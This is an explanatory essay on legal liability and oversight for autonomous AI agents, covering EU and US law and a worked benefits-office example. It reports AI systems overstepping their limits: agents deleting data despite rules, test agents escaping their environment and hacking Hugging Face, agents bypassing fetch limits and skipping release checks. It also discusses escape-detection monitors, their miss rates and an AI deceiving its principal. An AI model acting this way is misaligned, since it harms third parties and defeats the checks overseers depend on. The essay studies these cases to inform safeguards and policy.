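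Courts also lack a standard for judging care. In negligence cases, a claimant has to show that someone fell short of what a reasonable person in that role would have done. For surgeons and brokers, courts can draw on licensing rules, professional codes and decades of earlier cases. AI agents have benchmarks, but a judge can't determine from a high score on a programming test whether a company should have let the agent delete files.

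Even a clear standard of care would leave some harm uncompensated. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk. A vendor that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how many agents to run. Under strict liability, which doesn't require fault, it would pay for those accidents too.

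Some scholars would treat the AI provider as an employer. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI agents badly. To decide what falls within the scope, courts ask whether the conduct was foreseeable and whether the employee was serving the employer or himself. For example, American courts have treated drunkenness as a risk of employing sailors but not of employing truck drivers. An AI agent doesn't get drunk or run private errands, so courts would lack the facts they usually rely on to place an act outside the job.

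This objection seems stronger for some cases than for others. The agent that wiped PocketOS's data was trying to finish its task, and a court could easily treat the deletion as part of its job. It is less obvious how a court should treat OpenAI's models, which left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Cheong and colleagues still accept the idea behind employer liability, that the party best placed to manage a risk should bear it. They would apply it through other means, such as strict liability for defined kinds of harm and rules that make a company disprove a claim when the company holds the evidence.

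### The case that existing law can largely cope

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that software doesn't respond to penalties as people do, but they don't think it needs to. Agency law lists the ways an agent can fail its principal or mislead others. Engineers can treat that list as a specification and build software that avoids those failures.

People have traded with distant strangers for centuries. Banks, insurers and shippers developed routines that let exporters send goods to buyers they have never met, and by 2022 these routines supported about $25 trillion of trade a year. Online shops added card payments and protections for buyers. An AI agent that buys a book has to use the same system. It normally sends its order through an API, an interface that accepts only certain kinds of request. It can't complete the purchase unless the shop cooperates,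 so a restaurant can decline an agent's mistaken order for a thousand pizzas.

They also want developers to train agents in the duties the law expects of human agents, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and to have agents explain their plans so that users can stop or reverse them. They oppose treating software as a legal person because companies could then use it to avoid responsibility.

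Much of this is persuasive for shopping, but it supports limits set before the agent acts more than review afterwards. An API that refuses unauthorised requests is one such limit, and so is an explanation that a user reads before approving a plan. Desai and Riedl are closer to Cheong and colleagues than they appear on whether accountability can replace these limits, because both expect most of the control to come from how companies build the agent and its surroundings.

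Their argument is weakest when nobody has agreed to deal with the agent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did not depend on the company's cooperation, because they exploited numerous vulnerabilities in its systems, according to the law firm DWT (2026). Even shops may have less power to refuse agents than the argument assumes. Amazon won an order that stopped an AI tool made by Perplexity from buying things on its site for users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court left its decision in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon can still try to block the tool by technical means.

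According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The decision was preliminary and concerned access, not damage. But if later courts applied the same reasoning to harm, responsibility would shift towards users, who are usually the least able to examine the agent or to pay.

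### Which agent acted, and for whom?

A court can't sanction anyone until somebody works out whose agent caused the harm. The police in Philadelphia had a false tip for more than two months without knowing that it came from Anthropic's model. Difficulty in tracing agents reduces deterrence in the same way as a low chance of detection. If victims can trace only one harmful act in ten, a company expects to pay a tenth of the damages.

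The law gives human agents an incentive to disclose whom they represent. Under the rule Desai and Riedl describe, an agent who makes a contract without disclosing this becomes a party to it himself, so the seller can hold him to it if the principal disappears. This rule would achieve little against an AI agent, which has no money and can't be a party to a contract. The seller needs to find a person or a company behind it.

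Identifying the company is sometimes enough. DWT reports that METR, investigating the Hugging Face attack, found about 700 agents taking part and more than 1,200 using an unauthorised message board. All of them were running in OpenAI's tests, so Hugging Face would not need to know which one did what. If 700 customers had each been running one of the agents that took part, knowing which agent did what would matter a great deal.

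Members of the US House of Representatives have proposed a bill that would be a partial remedy. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for identifying agents, so that companies can "know exactly who's behind them", in the words of one sponsor quoted in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet these standards, but the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and a company that intends to misuse its agents has little reason to adopt them.

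A label showing who owns an agent doesn't prove who gave it orders. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which a stranger gained administrator access by using a false display name. An investigator whose log recorded only that name would blame the owner. They recommend records that show which company shaped the agent's behaviour at each stage and when a provider's rules overrode the user's instructions. They argue that today's logs are designed for fixing bugs and are far from adequate for assigning blame.

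### The law in December 2026

The European Union has moved furthest towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

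Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several provisions respond to the difficulties that Cheong and colleagues describe:

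- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can still rebut this.
- Where several companies are liable, the injured person can recover everything from any one of them.
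- A distributor who can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked becomes liable itself.

A company that trains a model would probably count as a component manufacturer, and be liable if it agreed to the model's use in the agent and the fault was in the model. As long as manufacturers control the software, they also remain responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates.

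The directive covers a narrower range of harm than this suggests. It lets people, not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, property damage, and data loss. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. The table applies these rules to some examples, assuming the claimant can prove a defect.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
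|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the data are private |
| Causes a fire in a flat by misusing the heating controls | Yes, for injuries and private property |
| Deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No, because the victim is a company and the data are professional |
| Underpays a tenant | No, because he has lost only money |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about businesses that sell agents under their own brand. They will be liable for harm to people even if they weren't at fault, but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, leaves clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The people in the table's last two rows may still be able to sue under a contract or national negligence law, because the directive doesn't affect either.

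Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer whose model behaves in a way that no test had revealed will probably try this defence, but it would have to show that discovery was impossible, not just that its own tests missed the problem.

The directive recognises the judgment-proof problem but only partly addresses it. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. The victims might then get paid, but the scheme gives a company that cannot pay damages no added reason to be careful.

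National parliaments also have to pass laws to implement the directive, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what is missing by making it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Centre-right members replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is enough. The AI Act mostly sets requirements that apply before harm occurs, so the two sides were in effect disagreeing about the choice Shavell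 describes between liability and regulation.

In the United States, the law is less settled. Stanciuc notes in a report on the Trump administration's policy that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable under current law. Congress is considering several remedies. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. Representative Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

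Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

Courts have mostly been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had wrongly promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, Desai and Riedl recount. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and dismissed the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. Both cases are useful precedents,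 but they were about false statements, and neither court had to decide who pays when an agent does damage by acting through tools.

A case before the San Francisco Superior Court may come closer. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on the new rule about autonomous AI (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). If the court grants the order, a lawsuit about past harm will have produced another limit set in advance.

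## Which decisions need limits beforehand, and which can be left to review?

The benefits agent drafts letters, which can be changed before they are sent, and it may also be able to delete files permanently. An office that gave it the same discretion over both would be too strict about the letters or too lax about the deletions. Actions differ so much in how easily they can be reversed and how long errors take to detect that it makes more sense to choose a control for each kind of action.

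### Sorting what the benefits agent does

| Action | Can the office undo a mistake? | Who notices it, and when? | Control that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Yes, until somebody sends it | Whoever reads the draft, usually within a day | Wide discretion, with a person reading before it goes out |
| Paying a claim | Mostly, by topping up or by recovering money in instalments | Underpaid tenants sometimes, overpaid tenants hardly ever | A cap, with a random audit |
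| Stopping a payment | The money yes, an eviction no | The tenant, on the next payday | Notice and a waiting period |
| Deleting a file | Only from a backup that the agent can't reach | Perhaps nobody, until someone needs the file | No power to delete permanently |
| Publishing personal data | No | Perhaps someone within minutes, but too late | A ban, or approval by a person |

Of the four actions with effects outside the office, paying a claim is best suited to review. The office has to audit payments at random because overpaid tenants rarely complain. As in the earlier model, it can raise the cap as the audit improves.

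Stopping a payment needs tighter control than making one, even for the same tenant and the same sum. A tenant whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose his flat, whereas the office can recover some of the money it pays out by mistake. A rule that required approval only above £500 could leave out the tenant closest to eviction, who may get only £90 a week.

The office can let the agent move files to a bin that only a person can empty, which is better than requiring approval for deletions. The bin has to keep files for longer than the detection lag. If caseworkers open each file only at a yearly review, a file deleted after 30 days in the bin will usually be gone before anyone looks for it.

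Nothing similar works for personal data. If the agent publishes a woman's address by mistake, finding the mistake quickly means fewer strangers read it, but her ex-husband may already have seen it. If possible, the office should give the agent no access to the website.

An action's class depends on the office's systems as well as on the action itself. A draft is harmless only if no mailing program collects drafts every night and sends them. Classifying actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up across many actions, like the 300 payslip entries in the earlier example.

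Software companies already sort actions this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers for its coding agent. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model that can block the action before it runs. By default, that model has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as those that destroy data, weaken security or change shared systems.

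### Measures between a ban and an audit

Several limits set beforehand are mainly meant to make review workable. They let the agent act, but make its mistakes fewer or easier to reverse by the time somebody finds them.

#### Waiting periods

Suppose the agent stops 200 payments a day, ten of them wrongly, and each stop takes effect two weeks after the office writes to the tenant. If half of those ten tenants object in that time, five tenants a day will avoid a gap in their rent. Without the delay, the office would correct the same five mistakes, but only after the money had stopped.

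At £100 a week, the delay costs the office an extra £38,000 a day in payments to the 190 people whose payments it was right to stop, or £7,600 for each gap it prevents. That is poor value when the tenant has savings, but perhaps worthwhile when the landlord has already applied for eviction. So the office might use the waiting period only for tenants in arrears.

A waiting period helps only if someone can check the decision or object to it during that time. If the letter goes to an old address, the tenant won't know to object, and he will still lose his money, just two weeks later.

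#### Staged release

An office that gets an updated agent can give it 1% of the claims at first. In the earlier example, a bad update raised the error rate to 20%, which meant 2,000 errors a day on 10,000 claims. If the agent handled only 100 claims a day, it would make 20 errors a day, and a fault that took three days to find would affect about 60 people instead of 6,000.

The auditor has to read the claims the new version handled. If she draws 100 files at random from all 10,000, on average only one will come from the new version, and she will probably learn nothing about it. Staged release also does little about rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would appear about once in 100 days at this scale, and the office would probably have released the update fully by then.

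#### Rate and spending caps

If the agent normally stops about 200 payments a day, the office could set the payment system to reject any stops beyond 250 a day. If a fault made the agent stop payments at a rate of 4,000 a day, it would reach the cap in an hour and a half. Without the cap, it would stop 12,000 payments if the fault took three days to discover.

Reaching the cap is also a warning, so the cap shortens the detection lag as well as reducing the number of errors. But it works only against sudden faults. An agent that wrongly stopped 40 extra payments a day would stay under the cap for years.

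Spending caps limit the harm in a similar way. The office needs a daily cap as well as a cap of £500 per payment, because an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could otherwise pay out £5 million.

#### Approval for irreversible acts

The office can require approval beforehand for acts that nobody can undo and leave the rest to review. In the earlier example of 1,000 mistaken grants, a single irreversible loss made up most of the harm. If somebody had stopped that grant, the office could have corrected the rest afterward. But an approver might not have stopped it, because the fraudster's request may have looked like all the others.

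### When the office can't tell what the agent is trying to do

All of these measures assume that the agent does harm by mistake. An agent that intended harm would look for their weaknesses. Fudenberg and Liang, whose model of medical treatment came up earlier, study what a principal should do when an AI might intend harm.

They make strong assumptions. The AI knows the truth and wants either to help as much as it can or to do as much damage as it can. The principal knows from past records what share of people need treatment, so the AI can lie about which people need it but not about how many do. The AI only makes recommendations, and the principal can control it only by choosing what information it receives. She gains 1 for each person she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets nothing for anyone she doesn't treat.

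Suppose the "treatment" is a hardship grant and 40% of applicants need one. The office tells the AI which applicants changed jobs last year, also 40% of them, and asks how job changes relate to need. In the best case, the people who changed jobs are exactly the people in need, the AI reports this, and the office makes no mistakes. In the worst case, the people who changed jobs are still the ones in need, but the AI reports that none of them needs a grant and that two thirds of the other applicants do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the office's records. The office then pays the 60% who don't need a grant.

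If only 25% of applicants needed a grant, and the information split them into groups of 25% and 75%, this trick would fail. The AI could get the office to pay the larger group only by claiming that at least half of that group was in need. That would be at least 37.5% of all applicants, which the office would know was false. The AI could still misdirect grants to at most 25% of applicants.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that the dividing lines are one third and two thirds. Outside that range, each extra percentage point of people the AI can influence improves the best case as much as it worsens the worst case. A principal who treats these as the only two possibilities should then give the AI full information if it is more likely to be friendly than hostile, and none if it is more likely to be hostile. If she instead refuses to risk wrong grants for more than 10% of applicants, she should let the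 AI influence 10%.

Inside the range there is a third option, which they call a hedge. The table shows the choices when 40% are in need.

| Share of applicants that the information singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance that the AI is hostile is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | below one third |
| just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between one third and one half |
| none | 0 | 0 | above one half |

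A principal who grows more suspicious of the AI should first restrict its influence over the groups of applicants split most unevenly between those who need a grant and those who don't. She would restrict it for a group in which 65% need a grant before one in which 52% do, because restricting it for the first group loses less of the benefit of using the AI.

The even odds apply only if a wrong grant does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did three times as much harm, the office in the 25% example should withhold the information whenever the chance of hostility was above one quarter. So when mistakes are very harmful and permanent, it can be right to restrict an agent that is probably on the office's side.

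This kind of limit works without detection, correction or deterrence, so it is useful where review fails. But few of the agents described so far tried to do as much damage as possible. The model also covers only one round of decisions, whereas an office that reviewed its grants would soon find that the money had gone to the wrong people and could stop listening to the AI.

### Why delegating everything is so demanding

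A less hostile agent can still be unsuitable for unlimited discretion. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should be willing to hand over every decision that could arise. They assume that principal and agent each choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and aims. The agent knows its own beliefs and aims, but the principal may be unsure of them. They also assume that the possible decisions are varied enough that options can be combined into new ones, such as "do this if the tenant has children and that if he hasn't".

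Under these conditions, they prove that delegating always leaves the principal at least as well off only if she and the agent agree almost completely. Whenever she would strictly prefer one option to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that option too.

Even a small disagreement matters. Suppose the agent will accept one extra wrong refusal if that saves claimants a total of 20 hours of waiting, but the office would accept it only to save 30 hours. They disagree only about savings between 20 and 30 hours. But if "every decision" includes a choice between one wrong refusal and 25 hours of waiting, the office would rather make that choice itself, and the condition fails. The office could still delegate all the choices outside that range without losing anything, and the agent may well handle them better than the office's staff.

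The result applies only to a principal who wants delegation to be at least as good as not delegating in each possible decision. A principal who cares about how well delegation does on average might delegate everything to an agent that is often right. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent with more options will also face different decisions, which may be better or worse than the ones the principal would have faced.

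Their model also has no review, so every decision stands. They briefly consider a principal who learns by trial and error whether to delegate, and observe that this works less well as the stakes rise. An office can judge its agent's writing from a few hundred draft letters, but it wouldn't want to discover that the agent is bad at keeping secrets only after it had published a few hundred addresses.

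### What narrow limits cost

Limits prevent an agent from using some of what it knows, as happened when the rulebook stopped the warehouse worker's benefit. They can also cause harm that nobody can undo. Suppose the office wants people to hear about decisions on their own homes, so it requires its agent to send every decision to all joint tenants within 24 hours. The agent notices that one tenant's new address is a women's refuge and that the other tenant is the man she left. A caseworker with discretion would hold the letter back, but an agent that must follow the rule will send him the address.

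The office can reduce this problem by letting the agent stop and ask. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, build a theory of oversight around this idea. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing patterns of actions can come too late for harm that becomes visible only as it accumulates. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. She sets out beforehand which rules and values apply and when the agent must consult her, instead of reading each reply. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions.

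Baum and colleagues see this as adding to review, not replacing it, which seems right. An instruction to ask when in doubt helps only if the agent has doubts. The agent might well pause over the refuge, but if it confidently misreads four-weekly pay, it won't ask, and the office will need an audit to find the mistake.

### Approval that becomes automatic

Approval by a person also works less well than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad.

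In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

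Anthropic now offers an automatic check instead, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Having a person review the commands it let through would have helped very little, since testers stopped only 6 of those 116.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and the testers were working on somebody else's project, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But results from real use also favored the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own setting, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

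To approve all 10,000 decisions a day at 30 seconds each, the benefits office would need about 11 full-time staff. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would catch about seven of the agent's 50 daily errors. Seven may be optimistic, because a wrong benefit decision is probably harder to spot than a dangerous command.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to abandon a strict limit, which leaves them less protected than a moderate one they would have kept. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In June, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

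People reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a question about the whole job than to the fiftieth question about a single command. The benefits office should probably ask for approval a few times a day and tell the approver what is at stake, for example that no other copy of a file exists.

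None of this supports relying on after-the-fact review alone. The automatic check still limits the agent before the command runs, with software in place of the person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits that agents work around

Agents sometimes bypass the limits set for them. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In another case Anthropic describes, an agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task, not to hostility.

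Similarly, a benefits agent that may pay no more than £500 at a time might pay a tenant £500 and then £400 if it assesses his need at £900. The office could prevent this by capping the total per tenant and having the bank enforce the cap. An instruction not to pay more than £500 is much weaker because the agent might ignore it, as another agent ignored PocketOS's rule against destructive actions.

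Automatic checks also miss things. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's check missed 17%. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

So limits need review too. An auditor can use a log of blocked attempts to see which limits an agent repeatedly runs into, even when no harm has resulted. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, on the reasoning that an agent that keeps running into limits needs a person's attention.

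### What companies and regulators do

Anthropic changed its balance between limits and review after the security incidents described earlier. It had monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but it admitted in August that it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on the set-up of each test environment to keep the models off the internet.

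It now uses a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks the outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual security safeguards to follow these practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone confirms this before each one begins.
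- The model first tries to break out of the environment under close supervision, so that people can find the gaps.
- Someone checks that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way round it.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do. It should tell the model not to use the internet, and should not claim that there is no internet, since that claim may turn out to be false.

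Anthropic also kept its reviews and extended them to most of its internal use of agents. It has reason to want several layers, because it found that the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it had studied most closely.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar arrangement years earlier, in its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Within the limits, brokers can trade as they like. Setting limits beforehand suits this business because a faulty program does its damage far too fast for a reviewer to stop it.

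The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital's unconnected limit failed to stop the firm's orders. The regulator later fined the firm $12 million for breaking the rule. A legal duty to have limits therefore depends partly on accountability after the fact, because somebody has to check that the limits work and punish firms whose limits don't.

The European Union's AI Act also combines the two. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also stay aware of the human tendency to rely on such systems too much. The 97% approval rate suggests that this last requirement will be the hardest to meet. Article 73 requires providers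 to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

The oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the Act's Chapter III obligations for high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as a benefits agent, is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt, which explains that the technical standards and official guidance are not ready.

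The duty to report incidents is outside Chapter III, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk, so the duty may have little practical effect on a benefits agent before December 2027.
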